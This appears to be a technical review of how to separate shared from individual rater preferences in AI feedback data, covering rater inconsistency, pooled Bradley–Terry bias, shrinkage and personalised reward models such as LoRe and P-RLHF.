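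How much taste people share depends on what they are judging. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of image. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) reanalyzed the open data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for buildings and interiors, and 0.31 for art. Squaring these values gives a rough estimate of the shared part of the variation, from 72% for faces down to 10% for art. Vessel and colleagues found similar test-retest reliability in all five domains, so noise cannot explain the drop.

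Vessel and Rubin had earlier found the same pattern when people chose between two pictures instead of scoring them. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports that agreement between observers was 46% for real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images, while each person's preferences stayed consistent for both.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that people's tastes are more alike for natural things, such as faces and landscapes, than for things people make. This pattern did not extend well to sound in a study by Bruder and colleagues, who asked 62 people how much they liked recordings of 22 singers performing in five styles. They predicted that listeners would agree least about opera, which they considered the least natural kind of singing, but listeners agreed more about opera than about pop. Preferences were highly individual in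 every style.

The shared part of the variance also depends on the study's design. According to *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, it is larger when people judge simple visible traits such as masculinity than when they judge trustworthiness. It is also larger when the faces are more varied, and when people answer yes or no instead of using a scale with several points. A preference pair is also a forced choice, so percentages from a rating scale may not apply to it exactly.

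A large individual part is useful only if a model can learn it from the available data. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested this on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters by fitting a personal model to a few of each person's judgments and predicting the rest. In a dataset of facial attractiveness ratings from 2,501 people, using 20 ratings per person raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. The gain for artworks was about three times as large, at 0.092. It was 0.01 or less in two face datasets where raters closely agreed, and Higashi detected none for the pleasantness of smells, though only 55 people rated those.

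The share of variation that comes from individual taste probably differs as much across types of AI response as it does across these domains. By analogy only, judging a factual answer may resemble judging whether a face looks masculine, while judging a poem may be closer to judging abstract art. A dataset that mixes the two kinds of prompt would give an average that describes neither.

### Repeated judgments of AI responses

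Comparable percentages for AI responses are missing. Measuring them requires the same person to rate the same output more than once, which Ghafouri and colleagues note is rare in the most widely used feedback datasets. They looked for the closest substitute in two datasets with some overlap.

PRISM found 683 cases in which a participant had scored two very similar exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The paper also reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, and that the average difference across all the pairs was 23.7 points. That average is hard to reconcile with 80% of the pairs differing by less than 15 points, so the overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain.

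In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One participant rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to content on which nobody could be expected to hold a view. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one person scored the same reply at 87 one time and 54 another.

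These cases show that raters can be very inconsistent, but we can't estimate r_self from them. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, and an estimate would need all the identical exchanges, including those that got the same score twice. Exact repeats in PRISM are also likely to be routine exchanges such as greetings, where people have little reason to prefer one response over another.

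The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers compared each rater's scores for two prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 71% of 281 cases, the two scores were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The differences in wording may explain some of these gaps. Raters were also judging how harmful a request was, which is a different task from choosing between two answers.

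Surprisingly, raters who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random error around a common view. Another possible explanation is that strict raters look consistent because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. If so, filtering for consistency would partly select for strictness and remove real disagreement along with the noise. Age, ideology and other personal characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen for it in advance.

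### Noise that looks like taste

The lack of repeats in Chatbot Arena has led to the strong claim that aggregate rankings fail to capture what most users prefer. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) draw this conclusion in *Personalized Benchmarking*. They ranked 20 language models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes in a release of Arena conversations, then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 under Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, and only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once.

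But the users supplied an average of 59 queries each. If each query produced one vote, a typical model appeared in about six of a user's votes, and most of the 190 possible pairings of models never occurred. Rankings built on so little data would differ even if all the users had the same taste. Suppose everybody prefers model X to model Y 60% of the time. After three votes each between the two, 35% of users will have chosen Y more often, and their personal rankings will place Y above X.

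Statisticians call the effect of such noise on a correlation *attenuation*. If a ranking's reliability is the correlation it would have with a second ranking made from the same amount of fresh data, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the personal ranking × reliability of the overall ranking).

The overall ranking rests on far more votes, so its reliability should be close to 1. Gârbacea and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between personal and overall rankings under Elo. If the personal rankings had a reliability of 0.18, the observed correlation would be at most √0.18, or about 0.43, even if every user's true ranking matched the overall one. If their reliability were 0.6, the same figure would imply a true correlation of 0.56 and a substantial difference in taste.

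A *split-half check* would show which is closer to the truth. The analyst randomly splits each user's votes in half, makes a ranking from each half, and correlates the two rankings. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the ranking from all the votes is about 2h/(1 + h). An h of only 0.10 would give a reliability of 0.18, the level at which noise alone could explain the Elo result. The analyst should also correlate halves from different users, because two halves from the same user will agree partly through preferences that everyone shares. Only the extra agreement within a user is individual.

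Even that extra agreement may come from the topics a user asks about rather than from taste. Splitting the votes by date is a stricter test than splitting them at random, because a random split can put votes from the same day in both halves, so the user's mood or habits that day affect both.

Gârbacea and colleagues assessed reliability in other ways. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.10 for the average Bradley–Terry correlation and tested whether the average differed from zero. The interval shows that the average is close to zero, but very noisy rankings would also produce an average close to zero. They also point out that under Bradley–Terry only 9.6% of users' rankings correlated significantly with the overall one. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so the test would miss many users with fairly ordinary tastes. None of these analyses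 tests whether a user's ranking would be the same if it were measured again.

The gap between the two methods is a reason for doubt. Both used the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste cannot explain why one gives 0.43 and the other 0.04. The paper suggests that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it could equally be more sensitive to noise. For example, if a model wins all of its few votes, the Bradley–Terry strength that best fits those votes is infinite, and the software has to stop at some arbitrary value. If Bradley–Terry picks up more individual taste, its rankings should be more consistent in a split-half check.

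The study does offer one piece of evidence that the rankings contain a signal. A neural network given a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's ratings of the models better than the average user's ratings did. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry, which would not be possible if the rankings were pure noise. But the researchers measured this on 18 users and chose each network's design by its error on those same users, which makes the result look better than it would on new people. Since the inputs included each user's topics, the network may also have learned which models are good at which topics.

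### Taste that looks like quality

Sadab and Sakhawat found the opposite mistake in their own earlier analysis of the emoji ratings, which had treated three people's preferences as differences in quality between models. Each rater scored all eight models on all 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The results look decisive when analyzed in the conventional way, with significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models.

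The usual test compares the variation between models with the leftover variation in individual ratings. The ratio, called F, was 18.6, far higher than chance would produce. That comparison is right if the question is only about these three raters. If the question is what Bangla speakers in general would prefer, the test also has to account for the chance that three other raters would have ranked the models differently. It then compares the variation between models with the *system-by-rater* variation, which is how much the raters disagree about which models are better. F fell to 0.59 (p = 0.76), so the models' average scores differed no more than disagreement among the raters would produce by itself. When the researchers treated each rater as a single observation, none of the 28 differences remained significant.

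Removing each of the three raters in turn changed the winner in two cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another. Using more sentences would have measured these raters' preferences more precisely, but would not have made the raters more representative. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a dependable ranking would take 27 raters. That number may be too low, because it assumes the observed differences between the models are real.

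The system-by-rater variation is the part relevant to individual taste. It was about 32 times as large as expected from the leftover variation, so it was not just noise. Each rater scored every model on 290 sentences, and their preferences among the models recurred from one sentence to the next. Because no rater scored the same output twice, the design can't separate noise from a rater's liking for one model's emojis on one particular sentence.

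Much of the disagreement seems to have been about answer length. The models averaged between 2.6 and 5.0 emojis per answer, and those that gave more tended to score higher. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points on the five-point scale and another's by 0.09, and made no clear difference to the third's. Most of the panel's average preference for longer answers therefore came from one rater.

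## Fitting a shared baseline and a deviation for each rater

An analyst who measures a rater's deviation from the wrong baseline will mistake shared preferences for personal ones. Published methods differ mainly in which part of the model represents the shared baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

Personalised reward models often start from an existing reward model trained on other people's choices. Eldagla and colleagues start from Skywork, an open model, as do Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *LoRe*, a widely used personalisation method. Both teams keep Skywork's internal representation of each response, a list of 4,096 numbers, and learn new weights for those numbers from datasets such as PRISM. The new weights capture what PRISM's raters like in general as well as how they differ from one another. If an analyst compares the result only with the original Skywork model, improvement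 from learning the raters' shared preferences also looks like personalisation.

Eldagla and colleagues measured the general part by giving every rater the same fitted weights. On one split of the data, Skywork's own scoring layer correctly predicted 59.0% of held-out choices in PRISM, and the shared weights predicted 63.3%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 63.6% and 70.5%. These gains of about 4 and 7 percentage points came without using any information about who made each choice.

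A pooled model that is too simple causes a similar problem. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) predicted choices in PRISM from each response's text features (such as length and formatting), the model that wrote it, and its position on the screen. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a stronger pooled model raised it by 1.11. Someone who compared a flexible personalised model with a simple pooled one could easily mistake the gain from better pooled modelling for a gain from personal information.

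A fair baseline therefore uses the same raters, training pairs and response features as the personalised model, gets as much tuning, and lacks only the rater's identity. One of Chen and colleagues' personal features measured how closely a response resembled what the participant had written about themselves. A response might do well because it resembles people's self-descriptions in general, so they also gave the baseline a measure of the response's similarity to texts by other participants.

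Coding errors can also spoil the comparison. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's public code took its reference direction from an internal layer of Skywork instead of the trained scoring layer. The code also formatted chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When they corrected the data, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. The LoRe team told them that the formatting error had also affected the published results.

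The analyst also has to decide how much each rater counts. Bose and colleagues average the prediction loss within each rater first, so everyone has equal influence. Eldagla and colleagues pool all the pairs, which gives more influence to people who judged more of them. If 10 raters judge 200 pairs each and another 90 judge 10 each, the first 10 supply 69% of the data. A pooled baseline will follow their tastes and make the other 90 look unusual. Equal weighting works better for a profile that compares someone with "most people".

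### What pooled choices estimate

Even with the right raters, a population reward model doesn't recover their average reward. Suppose that 70% of raters favour response A over B by a reward gap of 2, and the other 30% favour B by 1. The average gap is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters in the first group pick A 88% of the time, and those in the second pick it 27% of the time. A's overall share is therefore 69.7%. To reproduce this share, a single reward gap must be ln(0.697 / 0.303), or about 0.83.

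The estimate is too low because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A strong preference adds fewer votes per point of reward than a weak one. An approximation by the physicist David MacKay, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* uses in its training loss, shows how much disagreement compresses the pooled gap:

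pooled gap ≈ m / √(1 + πV/8),

where m is the average gap and V is its variance between raters. Here, V is 1.89 and the formula again gives 0.83.

The pooled gap of 0.83 predicts a stranger's choice better than the average gap of 1.1. It implies a 70% chance of picking A, which is correct, while the average gap implies 75%. But the pooled gap can be a very poor estimate of average reward, and the approximation breaks down when strong feelings are all on one side. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people favour an option by 1 and the rest oppose it by a larger amount, M. The average gap becomes negative once M exceeds about 2.3, but the pooled estimate stays positive however large M becomes.

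Aouad and colleagues also work out how much each rater contributes when the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is that rater's probability of choosing the first response, so the weight is small for raters who are nearly certain of most of their choices. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the most decisive raters are eventually ignored, but this overstates the effect. As a rater's preferences grow stronger, their weight falls in about the same proportion, so their influence on the fit levels off instead of disappearing.

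Their remedy is to train the model to minimise the number of choices it predicts wrongly, regardless of its confidence. This recovers the order of the average rewards if raters' deviations are symmetrical around the average. In simulations with AI stand-ins for real people, it reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the example with M, where the deviations are lopsided and most votes still go to the option with the lower average reward.

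More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. With only two responses, the Borda count is the vote share, which is why the pooled gap in the first example matched A's 69.7%.

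Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and all raters choose according to their ranking. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for a Borda count of 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, for a count of 70%. The pooled model therefore gives Y the highest reward, although most raters prefer X to both alternatives. Voting theorists call X the Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to select such an option.

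If nobody had seen Z, X would have come first, so the shared preference between X and Y depends on which other answers were in the dataset. Someone who picks X over Y will also seem to depart from the shared preference, even though they agree with 60% of raters. Where several people judged the same pair, the analyst should check the actual votes before writing "unlike most people" in a profile. The parallel with voting is inexact. Dai and Fleisig, cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while possible responses are practically endless and change as developers train the model.

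Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a lot to a poorer minority, but each choice records only which answer the user preferred, not how strongly. Training on the pooled choices therefore teaches the assistant to leave the information out.

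The pooled order matches the order of average rewards when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. Otherwise the limit that Shirali and colleagues proved applies, and anonymous comparisons may not reveal the average order at all. This is usually acceptable when building profiles, because the purpose is to predict choices. The baseline then estimates how people vote, and it shouldn't be used to judge which answer would do the most good.

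### The additive model

If φ(A) lists the features of response A, the additive model is

r_u(A) = φ(A) · (w + δ_u).

The population weights w are the same for every rater, and δ_u is rater u's deviation from them. If φ(A) represents A's features, the shared preference s(A) is φ(A) · w, and the individual part d_u(A) is φ(A) · δ_u. The features can be properties people can name, such as length and formatting, or a reward model's internal numbers. For a pair with feature difference x = φ(A) − φ(B), the predicted probability that rater u chooses A is σ(x · (w + δ_u)).

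Fitting means choosing w and every δ_u together to minimise

average prediction loss + λ_pop × ‖w‖² + λ_dev × (average of ‖δ_u‖² across raters).

The prediction loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the last two terms penalise large weights and large deviations. Eldagla and colleagues use essentially this objective.

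The two penalties need separate settings because the population weights and the deviations are estimated from very different amounts of data. Every pair in the dataset helps to estimate w, while δ_u may depend on only a few dozen. A single penalty strong enough to keep the deviations from overfitting each rater's training pairs would also shrink the population weights too much. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned the penalties on validation data, they chose 0.01 for the population and 10 for the deviations, the largest value in their main search.

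The penalty on deviations also removes an ambiguity in how preferences are split between w and the deviations. Adding some amount to w and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves all the rewards unchanged. If every rater likes lists, the model could record this once in w or repeat it in each rater's deviation. Repeating it incurs the penalty for every rater, so the fit puts it in w. As long as the penalty on w is weak, the deviations average close to zero.

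An older approach fits the two parts one after the other. Film recommenders commonly start with a baseline that combines the average rating, how highly the film is usually rated and how generously the viewer usually rates. They then model the rest of the rating as how well the film suits the viewer. Bose and colleagues trace LoRe to this line of work. Researchers studying personal taste in photographs have similarly trained a general model of image quality, then a second model to predict the *residuals*, the differences between one person's ratings and the general model's predictions.

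To do the same with preference pairs, the analyst fits a population model, holds its reward gaps fixed and estimates only δ_u. The population model can then be large and complicated while the deviation stays simple. But any errors in the first step, including the compression of pooled gaps, carry over to the second. In the earlier example, the baseline gap of 0.83 would give 70% of raters a deviation of +1.17 and the other 30% a deviation of −1.83. These average +0.27, so raters as a whole would appear to like A more than the population does. Subtracting the average deviation from each rater's deviation corrects this.

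A joint fit avoids the problem if each rater has judged enough pairs to estimate their own gap. The population gap then approaches the average of 1.1. If raters have judged few pairs and the penalty keeps the deviations near zero, the population gap falls back towards the pooled 0.83. Setting the deviations to zero after a joint fit can therefore give a different population gap from fitting a pooled model, so an analyst should compare the personalised model with both.

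### How much to shrink

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much raters truly differ and how precisely we can estimate one rater's deviation from their choices. Take a single feature, such as whether the answer is a list, and pairs in which only one answer has it. Suppose raters' true deviations are normally distributed around zero with variance τ². Let d be one rater's deviation as estimated from their choices alone, and let v be the variance of the estimate's error.

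There are now two sources of information about the rater. The population suggests a deviation of zero, with an uncertainty of τ², and the rater's own choices suggest d, with an uncertainty of v. The best combination weights each source by one over its variance:

estimate = (0/τ² + d/v) / (1/τ² + 1/v) = d × τ² / (τ² + v).

The fraction τ² / (τ² + v) is the weight on the rater's own data. To find v, note that a choice with probability p supplies p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the deviation. This is highest for an evenly matched pair, at 0.25. After n such pairs, v is about 4/n, and the weight becomes

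n / (n + 4/τ²).

Suppose the standard deviation between raters, τ, is 0.42, the Community Alignment figure from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). Then 4/τ² is about 22.7. With 16 informative pairs, the rater's own data get a weight of 16/(16 + 22.7), or about 0.4. With 5 pairs, the weight is about 0.2.

The table compares three ways of estimating a rater's deviation. The errors are averages of the squared difference from the true value.

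| Informative pairs | Weight on the rater's data | Error if the analyst assumes no deviation | Error using the rater's data alone | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With fewer than about 23 informative pairs, using the rater's data without shrinkage gives a larger error than ignoring the rater's individual taste. With 5 pairs, the error is more than four times as large. Shrinkage makes those 5 pairs useful, but only slightly.

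If the population model rates lists and prose equally and a rater picks prose in 12 of 16 pairs, that record alone implies a deviation of 1.1 towards prose and a 75% chance that the rater will pick prose next time. Shrinkage reduces the deviation to about 0.45 and the chance to 61%. If the rater had picked prose in 4 of 5 pairs, shrinkage would reduce the chance from 80% to about 56%.

A shrunken deviation also changes fewer predictions. A deviation of 0.45 towards prose reverses the predicted choice only when the population model favours the list by less than 0.45, which means it gives the list between a 50% and 61% chance.

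These weights assume evenly matched pairs. If the population model gives the likely winner a 95% chance and the rater usually agrees, each pair supplies about a fifth as much information as an evenly matched one. Sixteen such pairs would give the rater's data a weight of only 0.12.

In the additive model, the penalty on deviations does this shrinking automatically. If the analyst sums the prediction losses instead of averaging them, a penalty of ‖δ_u‖² / (2τ²) for each rater amounts to assuming normal deviations with variance τ². A τ of 0.42 gives a coefficient of about 2.8 on ‖δ_u‖².

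The analyst must estimate τ from the same noisy data. The spread of the raters' separate estimates is larger than τ because it includes the estimation error v as well as the real differences. With 16 pairs each and a true τ of 0.42, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.65. Using 0.65 for τ would raise the weight on each rater's data from 0.41 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues avoided this error with a split-half comparison. They divided each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the real spread from how the weights in the two halves varied together.

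Using a single τ is also a simplification, because raters may differ a lot over lists and hardly at all over spelling. The same penalty then shrinks the deviations for lists too much and those for spelling too little. A rater with extreme taste will look more ordinary than they are until they have judged many pairs.

### Where each method keeps the shared part

The additive model keeps the shared baseline in an explicit set of weights. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, apply it to AI-generated images. They compress about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and colour palette, into 50 dimensions and train a network to score images on each one. A user's weights are G + b_u, where G is common to everyone and b_u is the user's deviation, which a penalty keeps small. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, leaving out G lowered held-out accuracy from 77.1% to 76.4%.

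But G does not contain everything the users share. Bai and colleagues also train the scorer for each dimension to give higher scores to images that people preferred. The dimension scores therefore also reflect general appeal, and a user who puts a high weight on a dimension may be rewarding widely liked images as well as a particular style.

Li and colleagues store the shared part in an embedding, a block of numbers that the language model processes as though it were extra text before the prompt. Their method, P-RLHF, gives each known rater the embedding e_0 + o_u. The first part is generic and the second is the rater's offset. Training uses every pair twice, with the rater's embedding and with the generic one alone:

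total loss = α × (loss with e_0 + o_u) + (1 − α) × (loss with e_0).

The second term trains e_0 on everyone's choices without identifying the rater, so a newcomer gets roughly what ordinary pooled training would produce. α controls the balance between the two terms. The offset is added to the embedding, not the reward, and the language model processes the result in complicated ways, so the same offset may raise a response's reward on one prompt and lower it on another. This makes the offset hard to turn into a written profile.

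Li and colleagues relabelled a set of summaries so that seven of ten raters always preferred the longer one and the other three always preferred the shorter. With the generic embedding, the trained model wrote long summaries, as a model from ordinary pooled training did. For the three minority raters, it wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because an empty summary is the shortest possible and always picking the shorter text implies an infinite reward gap under Bradley–Terry. With real people, this result would be a reason to shrink the offsets, because a rater who always picks the shorter summary probably still wants a summary. The published objective does not penalize the size of the offsets.

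LoRe has no separate population term. It learns a few *basis rewards*, R_1 to R_K, that all raters share, and gives each rater a mixture of them:

r_u(A) = w_u1 R_1(A) + … + w_uK R_K(A).

A rater's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The shared part is whatever the basis rewards have in common. If each basis reward equals s(A) plus its own term, every rater's mixture includes s(A) in full, because the weights add up to 1. For a new rater, Bose and colleagues hold the basis rewards fixed and fit only the K weights. This takes far less data than training a new reward model, but the fit has no term that pulls a new rater's weights towards the average rater's when they are uncertain.

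*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also models each rater as a mixture, in this case of prototype raters. In one version, each person has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers responses closer to it. The paper suggests starting a new rater at the average of the known raters, which gives PAL a baseline for people with no data.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a similar design, with learned features that stay fixed while a new user's few choices determine the coefficients. They also analyse how many raters such a model needs. With m raters and n pairs from each, their limit on the difference between the training loss and the loss across the whole population shrinks roughly in line with

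√[(variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m].

Collecting more pairs from the same people reduces only the first kind of variation, so some error remains even with unlimited pairs per person. Adding raters reduces both kinds. For a fixed number of pairs, the limit on error is lowest when each pair comes from a newly sampled rater.

That advice is useful for learning features that apply to the whole population, but profiling a rater requires many choices from that person. A practical compromise is to learn the features from many people and then collect more pairs from the raters who need profiles. Barreto and colleagues also show that when everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between raters has no advantage over a pooled one and generally needs more data.

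*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* adds a measure of uncertainty. It criticises earlier factorisation methods for estimating each rater in isolation and treating every rater's estimate as equally certain. This criticism is fair for how LoRe fits new raters, but mixed-effects models such as Bai and colleagues' already share information across raters through the population weights.

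In the variational method, a network reads each of a rater's pairs and produces an estimate μ_i of their preferences with a variance σ_i². The combined estimate is

μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²),

so clearer pairs count for more. This is the same weighting rule as in shrinkage, applied to pairs. The method then compares the rater's estimate and uncertainty with K shared preference types and turns the similarities into non-negative weights that add up to 1. Part of the training loss keeps raters close to this set of types, so the shared part is a collection of common tastes instead of a single average.

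The training loss also uses MacKay's formula to discount predictions on which the types in a rater's mixture disagree. The types can disagree because the rater has supplied little data or because the rater has mixed tastes. A person who consistently likes both formal and playful answers may therefore receive the same discount as someone who has supplied little data.

### Opposite tastes and interchangeable directions

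Requiring non-negative weights can make opposite tastes harder to represent. Suppose there is a single basis reward, which measures how list-like a response is. Ana likes lists and Chloe dislikes them, so Ana needs a positive weight and Chloe a negative one. Under LoRe's constraints, both weights must be exactly 1. Even if they only had to be positive, the model would predict that both raters rank every pair of responses in the same order and differ only in how sure they are.

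Adding a second basis reward that measures how much a response avoids lists solves the problem. Ana can put most of her weight on the first and Chloe on the second. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this using artificial raters with opposing tastes. With one basis reward, LoRe did no better than chance, while a model with signed weights predicted 89% of held-out choices. LoRe needed two basis rewards to match it. Non-negative weights can therefore represent opposite tastes, but they may need two basis rewards for each such dimension instead of one.

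Signed weights make the individual basis rewards impossible to interpret. Suppose one basis reward measures length, the other measures warmth, and Ana's weights on them are 2 and 1. The model could instead use "length plus warmth" and "length minus warmth", with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Adding these up gives 2 for length and 1 for warmth, so every prediction stays the same. In general, if the columns of a matrix V hold the basis directions, any invertible matrix M gives an equivalent model:

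V w_u = (VM)(M⁻¹ w_u).

The penalties used by Eldagla and colleagues do not uniquely determine the columns of V, because they depend only on the products V w and V δ_u. An analyst who labels the first column "likes warmth" could refit the model, get identical predictions and find that the column now means something else.

Requiring each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 narrows the choice of basis rewards but generally doesn't determine it. For example, if there are two basis rewards and no rater puts more than 75% of their weight on either, the two can be moved closer together and everyone's weights adjusted without changing any prediction.

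The rater's full feature weights, the population weights, and the difference between them don't depend on the choice of basis, so Eldagla and colleagues report only these combined directions. When they need separate axes to interpret, they calculate them from the raters' deviations by finding the directions along which they vary most, then rotating those directions to make them easier to read.

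## Finding which preferences divide raters

A fitted deviation is a list of weights on a reward model's internal numbers. It may predict a rater's choices well without showing which properties of a response the rater cares about. To write a profile, an analyst needs properties that people can name and needs to know which of those properties raters disagree about.

### Turning pairs into named properties

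Movva and colleagues first analyse how the two responses in a pair differ, without using the raters' choices. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one list from the other. They then train a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This small network learns 32 features but has to reconstruct each difference from only about four of them, which encourages each feature to represent a single recognisable property. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of the property, negative if the second has more, and zero if the pair doesn't differ on it.

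The features come without names, so for each one Movva and colleagues gave a language model five response pairs with large values on that feature and asked it to describe what set the responses apart. Another model then judged 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers dropped the feature if the judgments did not significantly match its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed.

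The resulting list shows which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction for conversations about their values, but the two lists are quite different. PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with a subject such as abortion. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, probably because the model that wrote them had instructions to vary the values.

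### A slope for the dataset and a slope for each rater

Only then do the choices come in. For each feature j, Movva and colleagues fit

P(A over B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where z_j is the pair's value on the feature in standard deviations, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The slope β_j measures how the property affects the choices of the whole pool when length stays the same. In Community Alignment, a direct, on-topic answer is 36 percentage points more likely to win, and an answer in paragraphs instead of bullet points is 48 points less likely to.

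To see which features divide people, they give every rater u a separate slope:

β_ju = β_j + δ_ju, with δ_ju ~ N(0, τ_j²).

The spread τ_j is the standard deviation of the slopes across raters, and it measures how subjective the feature is. To estimate it, Movva and colleagues first run a separate regression for each rater, which gives a slope and a standard error. They then use meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, to estimate how much the slopes vary beyond what the standard errors would produce. When they split the raters into two halves and ranked 31 features by spread in each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

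The table shows the five features with the largest spreads and one of the two with the smallest. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the share of raters whose slope has the opposite sign to the average is Φ(−|β_j| / τ_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column applies this formula to the rounded figures. It gives 19% for prose, while Movva and colleagues report 18%.

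| What the response does | Average slope | Spread | Raters on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prose, not a bulleted list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text as plain prose, with no outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Gives practical suggestions without turning to ethics or philosophy | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
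| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Does not discuss food | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters differ most over prose versus lists, with nearly twice the spread of any other feature. But the spread doesn't show how many raters disagree with the majority. Raters differ as much over practical suggestions as over sustainability, yet only about 4% dislike practical suggestions, because the average preference for them is so strong. Nearly four in ten raters are in the minority on food, but almost all the slopes are so close to zero that food hardly affects anyone's choices.

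The slopes are also hard to interpret because they are per standard deviation of a feature that is usually absent. If the prose feature is as common as the average feature, it is zero in seven out of eight pairs and typically about 2.8 standard deviations in the rest. When it is present, the average rater has a reward gap of about −1.05 and picks the prose answer 26% of the time. The list wins the other 74%, which is consistent with the 48-point effect on winning. A rater whose slope is one standard deviation above average picks the prose slightly more than half the time, and one whose slope is one standard deviation below average picks it 10% of the time.

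On pairs that actually compare prose with a list, the spread between raters is closer to 1.2 than to 0.42. The larger spread makes a rater's own choices more trustworthy, so after 16 evenly matched pairs, those choices would get a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.41.

### What the slopes can hide

The slope model takes one feature at a time, so two features may measure the same taste. The top two features in the table are both about plain prose, and a rater who dislikes formatting would probably stand out on both. A profile that listed them separately could count one preference twice.

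A feature's name can also be misleading. Mentioning sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 points, although 75% of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A rater with a strongly negative slope may dislike environmentalism, or may only dislike digressions and want to read about sustainability when they have asked about it. The features describe only the responses, so the model can't distinguish these two kinds of rater.

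Because Movva and colleagues hold length constant, their ranking can't show whether raters disagree about length. Raters in PRISM do disagree about it. Chen and colleagues compared each participant's scores for answers to the same prompt and estimated how much weight the participant gave to each of 12 text features. They let the weight vary both between participants and between one participant's conversations. Without the variation between conversations, someone who happened to want detail on two questions could appear to always like long answers.

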